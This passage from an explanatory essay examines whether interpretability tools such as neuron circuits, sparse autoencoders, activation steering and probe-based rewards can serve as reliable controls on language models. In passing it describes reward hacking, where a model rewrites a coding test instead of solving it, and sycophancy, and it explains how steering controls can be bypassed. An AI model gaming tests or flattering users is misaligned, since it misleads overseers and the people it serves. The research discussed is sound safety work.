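Arora and colleagues measured something close to this for subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and their score $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They ranked neurons by estimated contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. To remove a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average. A circuit $C$ is faithful if it can do the job with everything else removed:

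$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{E[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{E[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate neuron removed. For the companion measure, completeness, they removed the circuit and kept the rest.

Suppose the intact model favours the right verb by 4 points and the fully ablated model by 0. A circuit that reaches 3.8 points by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the rest of the network reaches only 0.2 points without the circuit, completeness is 0.05. Low completeness is good because it means the network has almost no backup outside the circuit.

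Arora and colleagues came close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0 with about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. They also traced a question in which the model has to work out a city's state, which isn't given, and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried the individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. These results contradict the idea that every behaviour is spread across the whole network. However, the grammar test used only four sentence templates, and subject-verb agreement is one of the most regular patterns in language.

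*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched more widely, looking for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing the behaviours in advance. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. The successes included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On the remaining prompts, the method may have missed small groups, or there may be none.

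Facts seem to be more spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could follow how the model recalled it, but that doesn't make the recall easy to edit. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An operator who silenced that neuron to discourage talk of password cracking would also weaken the answer about the Bible.

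### Boiten's argument from software engineering

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, spent his first 20 years of research on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to make software meet exact specifications. In *Does current AI represent a dead end*, an article for the British professional body BCS, he argues that large neural networks lack compositionality, the property engineers depend on to manage any large system. Engineers can understand a compositional system from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. They can therefore build and check each part separately, and reuse it later, relying on its interface without looking inside again.

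A neural network, by contrast, has what Boiten calls emergent behaviour. Each neuron follows an exact formula, but the formulas and connections explain little of what the network does. He argues that a network therefore has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to its function, and that engineers can only test it as a whole. They can't test every input, and if a model picks its words partly at random, a correct answer doesn't guarantee that it will answer the same question correctly again. Since the whole system takes part in every computation, testers also can't say how much of it their tests have covered. Retraining a model to fix one error may introduce others, because the changes aren't confined to one part of the network. He concludes that nobody should use such systems for serious applications.

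Parts of this are too strong. Some internal structure does relate to a function, such as a circuit of 200 neurons that handles verb agreement. Also, not all of the system matters much on every input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied an open model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. Testers could therefore record which neurons had ever been strongly active and use that as a rough measure of test coverage.

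It would be very rough, because an average loss can hide rare failures. If the loss was 2.0 before the removal, it rose by 0.058 per token. If all of that increase fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of the right token in those places would drop by a factor of about 330, and those might be the places an operator cares about.

Boiten also says that regression testing, or rerunning old tests after a change, isn't possible. But OpenAI did it when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, although its engineers couldn't work out from the change which tests they needed to rerun.

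That is a problem about interfaces, and Boiten seems to be right about it. In an ordinary program, the module that calculates doses has a declared interface, and development tools can list every other module that calls it. In a transformer, every later layer reads the whole residual stream, and nothing records which later neurons depend on which earlier ones. Researchers can trace the dependencies for particular inputs, but as Arora and colleagues note, both the relevant neurons and their connections may change with the input. Their verb circuit describes what happened on certain sentences, which is weaker than the rule a software interface gives an engineer about what will happen on every input.

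### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to recover better parts than neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The first half of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list,

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

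where $g$ is a nonlinear function and most entries of $f$ are zero. The second half tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction for each entry that isn't zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries. An operator might hope to find an entry for medical doses and use it as the missing handle.

But the autoencoder is a neural network too, and its training doesn't fully determine its internals either. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported training sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures, along with duplicate features and features that split into several narrower ones. Common summary scores aren't enough to identify which features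 to trust, since an autoencoder can score well on a network whose weights are still random.

Sparse autoencoders also rebuild the activations only approximately, and Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. If an operator sets the dose feature to zero but leaves the error term in place, any information about doses in the error term can bypass the control.

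This doesn't show that the original network is disordered, because its weights are the same in every run and only the description changes. That instability is a good reason not to build a permanent control on one dictionary, and a reason to look again at neurons, which are part of the model and don't need a second round of training to extract. A network trained afresh would also have different neurons, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, so an engineer's notes on a model might remain useful after further training.

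### The case that neurons are already clean

For years researchers had found neurons very hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their small model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and that a project he started at OpenAI, also in 2023, could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He argues that poor tools and correctable flaws in early networks caused most of the difficulty.

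Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he wrote with Chris Olah and others presented it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now says the neuron responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

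The same 2020 paper described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons, which researchers took as an example of superposition. The theory requires a later neuron to read the combination back out, but Cammarata says none does, and he knows of no published second example with the right shape. He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but he says 99 to 100% were in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. This fits the earlier result with the softmax linear unit and is a case of underspecification helping engineers.

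Cammarata's evidence for language models is less complete. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He counts poles because a neuron in such a model can be strongly active in either the positive or the negative direction, and the two can mean different things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the auditor has to decide how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and cautions against relying too heavily on the exact numbers.

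He thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to during training. He describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history is plausible and makes the neuron much less mysterious, but the neuron still isn't specific enough to be a good control. An operator who turned it down to reduce talk of home repairs might also affect words that merely contain "iy".

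In his review of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses one model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the source of the original 1.7%, and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is about four percentage points. Because the network is the same, the increase must come from better tools, looser criteria or both.

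Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His worry about the definition is fair, because a person can nearly always find something in common among a page of images. After years of looking at the same neuron, Cammarata saw the V shape within seconds.

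A better test of a description is whether it predicts something new, and Tigges and colleagues tested this in November. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model then used only the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, counting only damage that a simulation could repair. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

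These results are much better grounds for optimism than the essay's percentages. The 95% is the least impressive of the three, since telling text about Colorado from random text is easy. Telling it from text about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation result is more convincing because it checks what the neuron contributes to the model, but it covers strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. They also report that some neurons are polysemantic, including one that is used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes.

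Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, has an obvious interest in the result, so Shone and Dunlap's work is a useful partial check from outside the company. They looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns one occasion at a time. The "John" neuron passes their test on every occasion, even though it helps recall two unrelated facts.

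### If most neurons are readable

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, polysemantic neurons would no longer be much evidence for superposition, and operators wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder whose features changed from one run to the next. The claim that trained networks have no structure anyone can relate to their functions would also be false.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, neurons would still interfere with each other in the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of those vectors could be at right angles to each other. Turning one neuron up would therefore shift the stream along directions that other neurons also use. The overlap may do little harm where neurons have related meanings, but someone has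 to measure that for each control.

Facts would still be stored redundantly, since Shone and Dunlap found the neurons readable and still had to change many of them. The network would also still lack interfaces, and Nanda's other objection shows why that is serious. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects is harmless by itself but might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but 459,000 neurons make about 105 billion pairs, and a list of what each neuron means doesn't include what the pairs mean. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates as in a jigsaw puzzle, with each explained neuron narrowing the possibilities for its neighbours. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative.

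Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic response to the essay, describes a future in which engineers could deactivate the undesirable parts of a model, such as those for cheating and deceiving. This assumes that what people find undesirable corresponds to parts of the network. Cammarata himself doubts that deception does. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he calls deception a useful first frame, but expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking.

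The health website has the same difficulty with doses. Its operator might find readable neurons for milligrams, for children's weights and for ibuprofen, but all of them would also fire on a packaging label, which the chatbot may quote, and on a news report about an overdose. The operator wants to forbid a particular use of these concepts together, in an answer to someone who may act on it, and the training loss never required the network to have a separate neuron for that combination. The operator can still steer the model by changing the activations of the neurons that do exist. Shone and Dunlap report in their second post that this works about as well as trained steering methods, so the value of readable neurons as controls depends a good deal on how precise steering is.

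## Can steering a finished network's activations serve as a control?

Steering tries to give a finished network the handle that training didn't provide. Without changing the weights, extra software usually replaces the residual stream $h$ at one or more layers with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets how far to push. On paper, $\alpha$ looks a lot like the drone's speed limit: a single number that an engineer can set and then test.

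### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The simplest way to find $v$ uses two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. Suppose the health website's operator wants answers that send people to a pharmacist. The operator collects some answers that do this and some that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the stream at one layer. Say the stream has only two numbers. The pharmacist answers give (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average (4, 3), and the others give (0, 0) and (2, −2), which average (1, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

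A new question produces the stream (2, 1), whose reading, the dot product with $v$, is 2. Setting $\alpha = 5$ changes the stream to (5, 5) and raises the reading to 7, while $\alpha = -5$ changes it to (−1, −3) and lowers the reading to −3. Because $v$ has length 1, adding $\alpha v$ always changes the reading by $\alpha$.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five ways to compute such a direction, including the difference of means. Another is logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, which uses the weights that best separate the two sets of activations as $v$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the activations vary most, but not which way along it is positive, so the researchers use the correlation with the labels to choose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a ready-made set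 of directions. The operator looks for a feature whose description fits and uses the direction that the autoencoder adds to the stream when that feature is active.

The effect of $\alpha$ on word choice is easiest to follow at the last layer. Ignoring the final rescaling, steering there changes the logit of token $t$ from $L_t$ to $L_t + \alpha\, v \cdot W_{U[:,t]}$. Suppose the next word should be "the", which has a logit of 6, while "pharmacist" has a logit of 1 and gains 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$. If these are the only candidates, the unsteered model writes "pharmacist" 0.7% of the time. This rises to 5% at $\alpha = 4$, 73% at 12 and over 99% at 20. By then the model writes "pharmacist" regardless of grammar. The steering also applies to the next token, so the model will probably write "pharmacist pharmacist pharmacist".

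The same value of $\alpha$ has different effects in different contexts. After "ask your", "doctor" might have a logit of 5 and "pharmacist" 4. Setting $\alpha = 4$ would then raise the chance of "pharmacist" from 27% to 73%, although it had little effect in the other sentence.

At earlier layers, a large push can also shrink everything else in the stream because of the rescaling before each layer. If the stream has length 10 and the operator adds a push of 30 at right angles to it, the total length is about 31.6. Rescaling to 10 then shrinks the stream's original contents, including whatever the model had computed about the question, to about a third of their former size. Smaller pushes do less damage, but they still disturb other features whose directions overlap with $v$.

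### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the ordinary alternatives on a much larger scale than earlier tests. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion weights. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of the models' SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Most of the steering methods learned their directions from these examples.

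The researchers then gave the steered model everyday instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(\frac{1}{2} + 1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 1.5$, and any zero makes the overall score zero. This is a sensible way to score a control, because a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" is useless even though it includes the concept.

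Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. They also tested most methods as detectors. The detection figure below is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
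|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly scored highest. An answer with no zero on any of the three scales scores at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, even partly. For the difference of means, it was at most about one in four.

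The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. An operator therefore can't choose a steering direction by how well it detects the behaviour.

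Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score rose at first, but at the earlier layers it fell again when $\alpha$ became too large. The usable range of $\alpha$ therefore has an upper limit, and for many concepts the model had stopped following the instruction before the concept appeared.

Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with the difference of means averaged 0.24 on both, so prompting's advantage grew with model size. The comparison is perhaps unfair, since companies train these models to follow instructions, but an operator choosing a control has no reason to correct for that.

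### How much of the gap was a labelling problem?

Even in the original results, the steering method ReFT-r1 came fairly close to prompting, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 at one layer of the smaller model. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction, but it is trained to make the model produce the wanted answers while that direction is active, whereas a probe is trained only to recognize a concept.

Wu and colleagues blamed part of the SAEs' poor result on their automatically generated labels, which often described individual words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by relabelling the features. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". They matched features to the tags whose posts activated them most reliably, and kept the 50 best pairs that passed their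 other filters.

Their method sets a feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. If $z_f$ is the feature's current activation and $d_f$ its direction, the new stream is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f,$$

so a feature that is already active gets a smaller push. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature, from values between 100 and 575. They present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength for each concept, so it may not explain much of the improvement.

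On several forums, the relabelled features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though not to prompting. This is good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than the original average suggests. But LoRA's score comes from an earlier, different set of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have improved too. The procedure selected its 50 pairs from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, so an operator who needs a feature for medical doses may not find one that steers well.

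The judge may have made all the steering scores too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly included the labelled subject but still received a zero for it. Even so, they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, which take less computation to find, steer about as well as trained methods, but this doesn't show that either kind of steering is precise.

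### Five hundred concepts in *Science*

The broadest positive results come from a study published in *Science* in February 2026. The preprint *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) had described the method. The method uses a recursive feature machine, which can learn a concept even when no straight-line rule separates the examples that have it from those that don't.

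The machine starts with activations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, labelled for the concept, and fits a predictor $f$ that judges a new activation by its distance from the labelled ones. Next, it works out which small changes to each activation would alter the prediction most, and combines the answers in a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{T}.$$

It then measures the distances again using $M$, so that differences in influential directions count for more, and repeats the process. The final $v$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, which is the most influential direction. For example, if the prediction always rises by 3 per unit of the first number and doesn't depend on the second, $M$ has 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $v$ is (1, 0). Beaglehole and colleagues find such a direction for every layer and add them all while the model runs.

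According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. The researchers steered some of the largest open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, and the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. Finding and applying a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Steering also improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating Python code into C++.

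In the preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues could also steer towards two concepts at once by adding a combination of the concepts' vectors, for example to change both the subject and the style of an answer. They could also learn a direction from graded examples, such as product reviews with different ratings, which is closer to adjusting a concept by degrees than to turning it on or off. However, the right steering strength still varied with the concept and the model.

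The researchers report that newer and larger models were more steerable. This is an encouraging sign that steering can produce the wanted effect in such models, though the pattern may depend on the method and the behaviour, since the difference-of-means method didn't improve with model size in AxBench. The finding also provides little evidence about side effects, which could grow along with the wanted effect.

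In MIT News, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the study's leaders, says the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AxBench, where each concept was something a person could ask for. Steering is more useful when the model doesn't respond well to a request, or when examples show the desired quality better than a description. But 512 successful directions don't show that a steered model outperforms a well-prompted one on most tasks.

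### Features that are readable but weak

For an operator to steer a model with a feature picked from a dictionary, the feature's label has to be right and the feature has to affect the output. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often both are true in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units on the image-processing part of one such model, LLaVA.

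An automatic tool gave each unit a name from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scored how well the name matched the images that activated it. To test steering, the researchers showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one unit to a high value, and asked for a one-word answer to what the image showed. The unit named "lake" scored well on this test if LLaVA answered "lake".

Only 18.84% of units were above average in both readability and strength, and 36.26% were below average in both. Another 19.87% were readable but weak, and 25.03% were strong but hard to read. These shares depend on using the average as the dividing line, so they don't measure exactly what fraction of units work.

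A unit's interpretability score poorly predicts its steerability score. Of the units with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. A convincing label is therefore only weak evidence that turning a unit up will have any effect.

The SAE may also have no unit for the concept an operator wants to control. It had units for 96.3% of the 1,197 basic visual concepts, but for only 55.3% of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on. It had units for 28.0% of 20,000 common English words.

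Kulkarni and colleagues repaired the dictionary by keeping the best 30,000 units and adding new ones, each trained to represent a named concept that the remaining units lacked. They call the result a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, or CB-SAE. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, accepted the paper for 2026, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the six authors work.

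The average steering score on the blank image rose from 0.203 to 0.250 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second version of LLaVA, it rose only from 0.177 to 0.189. Most of the first improvement seems to come from deleting weak units, because the old units that were kept averaged 0.252 and the new ones only 0.219. The new units can still help someone who needs a missing concept, but naming a unit in advance doesn't ensure that it steers the model to that concept. A unit named "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", but one named "canine" made it answer "computer".

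### Pushing away from a behaviour is harder

Most of these experiments test whether steering can add something to an answer, but a ban requires steering to remove something. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested steering both toward and away from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when an independent assessment would not.

Three Qwen3.5 models each wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to 1,400 requests with problems such as bad plans, false premises and faulty reasoning. For every SAE feature, Wang and colleagues averaged the five strongest activations in each answer. They used the direction of the feature with the largest average difference between the two answers as $v$.

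They then ran each model on new prompts without steering and sorted its answers into independent and sycophantic ones. In the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, a push of strength 3 towards sycophancy converted 128 of 146 independent answers, or 87.7%. An equal push away from sycophancy converted 109 of 190 sycophantic answers, or 57.4%. Answers that became repetitive or unclear counted as failures, and repetition became a problem at high strengths. The model with 35 billion weights showed a similar asymmetry.

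This may be because many parts of the network contribute to sycophancy, so strengthening one can be enough to produce it, but weakening one leaves the others in place. Later layers may also output zero for any reading below zero, as a ReLU does, so pushing the reading lower has no further effect along the intended path.

The design of the experiment may also explain some of it. Half of the new prompts ended with a plea for the model to take the user's side. Presumably, these prompts produced most of the sycophantic answers, so steering away from sycophancy had to work against an explicit request, while steering toward it usually didn't. The health website would still have this problem, because people who want a dose will generally ask for one.

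Wang and colleagues also added their sycophancy direction to the models' activations while fine-tuning them on sycophantic answers, then removed it afterwards. This left the models less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers did, by 53.5 percentage points in the largest model. Their explanation is that the added activation already produced some of the sycophancy in the training answers, so fine-tuning had less to change in the weights. At stronger settings, though, some random SAE directions reduced sycophancy just as much in the largest model, so a large effect doesn't by itself show that the chosen feature was responsible.

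The researchers had hoped that less sycophantic models would also refuse harmful requests more often. In the largest model, refusals rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusals also fell by 7.1 points, a side effect that measuring sycophancy alone would have missed.

### Steering against the five tests

Steering does reasonably well on reach when the aim is to make something appear more often, but much less well when the aim is to prevent it entirely. Subtracting a direction can make "mg" less probable without making it impossible, and the model may stop writing usable answers long before the probability is negligible. The honesty steering that undid about half of the misalignment from risky financial data is a fair example of the partial improvement to expect.

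The steering strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit, so an operator can calibrate it only by measuring its effects. Wang and colleagues tested strengths up to 4 on their smallest model and up to 20 on the next, and the size of the vectors differed between models. The operator has to plot the behaviour against $\alpha$ for each concept, layer and model, and again after an update. The resulting curve is still an average over prompts, and the effect of a single setting can vary a lot from one sentence to the next, as in the pharmacist example.

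Most of the evidence suggests that steering also changes behaviour it isn't meant to change. AxBench found that, with every method it tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Other side effects are harder to notice than this loss of general ability.

A fixed push isn't very robust either. Suppose the operator subtracts 5 along a dose direction because ordinary questions produce a reading of about 3. If a user's wording raises the reading to 9, the subtraction leaves it at 4, which is still higher than an ordinary question's reading before steering. Setting the reading to a fixed value, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, avoids this problem at that layer. With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the stream (2, 1), removing the whole reading gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with $v$ is zero. The reading after removal is zero at that layer however the prompt is worded.

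But that blocks only one direction at one point. Information about doses may remain in other directions or in an SAE's error term, and later layers may recompute it from what remains. Steering also doesn't affect the spreadsheet formula that calculates a dose after the conversation ends. It therefore fails the bypass test, even with a larger $\alpha$.

### Uses that don't need a guarantee

Steering works best where an occasional miss is acceptable and someone can measure the result. The health website might use it to make its explanations warmer or easier to read, if it checked that the content stayed correct. Steering is easy to try and undo, since switching it off restores the original model exactly. But the operator needs access to the activations, which a customer who rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have. Lack of access also kept the *Science* researchers from testing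 commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego.

Steering helps researchers test what a feature causes a model to do. If a feature seems to stand for baseball, they can turn it up and see whether the model starts writing about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this a useful check against labels that only reflect peculiarities of the texts used to find them.

The same directions can also be used to monitor a model without changing it. Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. On one benchmark, their best detector was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when prompted to judge the same material. The detector had a considerable advantage because it had been trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from that benchmark. Still, a website could use such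 a detector to hold back doubtful answers for a person to check, which avoids the damage caused by steering.

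## Can readings from inside a network guide its training?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so engineers have to keep applying it for as long as they want the effect. They can also use readings from inside a model to guide its training, so that the weights themselves change.

Ordinary reward usually depends only on whether the answer was right. Suppose a model can pass a coding test either by solving the problem or by rewriting the test, a form of reward hacking. Both routes earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely. But if they produce different activations, a probe can tell them apart, and the reward can depend on the route as well as the result.

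Goodfire's *intentional design* compares ordinary training to open-loop control, which acts without measuring its effect, as a toaster timer does. It aims for closed-loop control, which measures its effect and adjusts, as a thermostat does. Ordinary training does measure errors in the output at every step, so the comparison applies only to how the model arrives at the output.

### A probe's score as the reward

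Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which the company applied to hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights. Checking an answer such as a biography for false statements is slow because a person or another model has to look up each claim. The researchers did this once, using Gemini 2.5 with web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as true or false, and then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels.

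One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another classifies each as false or not. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes several possible corrections or retractions, and two more probes grade them, with the grades used as the reward. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, mostly through corrections or withdrawals made while the model was answering. For every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the trained model avoided about 10 without help. Inserting corrections early in an answer prevented another 35 by keeping later sentences from building on a mistake, and the model corrected or withdrew about 12 more. With the same probes and the same kind of corrections, the original model already produced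 about 31% fewer hallucinations, so RLFR is at least as much a way to monitor a model as a way to train it.

### Penalising what an answer depends on

RLFR judges what a model writes, but sometimes the problem is what the model used to decide. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without letting it affect the score. Someone who sees only the application and the score can't tell whether it did. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper from November, propose measuring this dependence inside the model and penalising it. They call the method reliance shaping. The training loss becomes

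$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\, E\left[\nu(z, v)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss, $z$ the activations at a chosen layer, $v$ the concept's direction and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The quantity $\nu$ measures how much the output depends on the concept. One version uses the gradient, $\nu = \nabla s \cdot v$, which is how fast the output score $s$ changes as the activations move along $v$. Another multiplies this by the concept's current reading, $z \cdot v$.

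Suppose the score is twice a number for gender plus a number for experience, and an applicant's activations are 3 for gender and 4 for experience. The gradient version gives 2 and a penalty of 4, and training can lower that penalty only by making the score depend less on gender. The multiplied version gives 2 × 3 = 6 and a penalty of 36. Training can lower that penalty by reducing either the 2 or the 3, so the model may stop representing gender altogether.

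### Birds, dogs and chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues began with Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, so a model could fit the labels equally well using the bird or the background. They trained all the weights of a small image model, DINOv2, then tested it on both kinds of bird against both backgrounds. With ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Reliance penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%.

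The researchers found the background's direction using 128 extra images, which showed 64 birds on each of the two backgrounds. These images supplied the information missing from the labels, so someone had to know about the shortcut and collect images that isolated it. Accuracy also depended on which direction they used. In a version with fixed activations, it was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe's direction, which fits AxBench's finding that good detectors can be poor controls.

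Reliance shaping can also apply a rule only under certain conditions. The researchers trained a classifier on top of a frozen DINOv3 Large, using photographs of English springer spaniels from a small subset of ImageNet. They trained it to rely on the dog's tongue when the tongue was visible and on the ears otherwise. Features from a sparse autoencoder identified the body parts and whether the tongue was visible, so nobody had to annotate the photographs. Heat maps of what influenced the classifier matched the rule, and covering parts of the image confirmed this. The experiment shows that such a rule is possible but doesn't measure how reliably a network would follow one.

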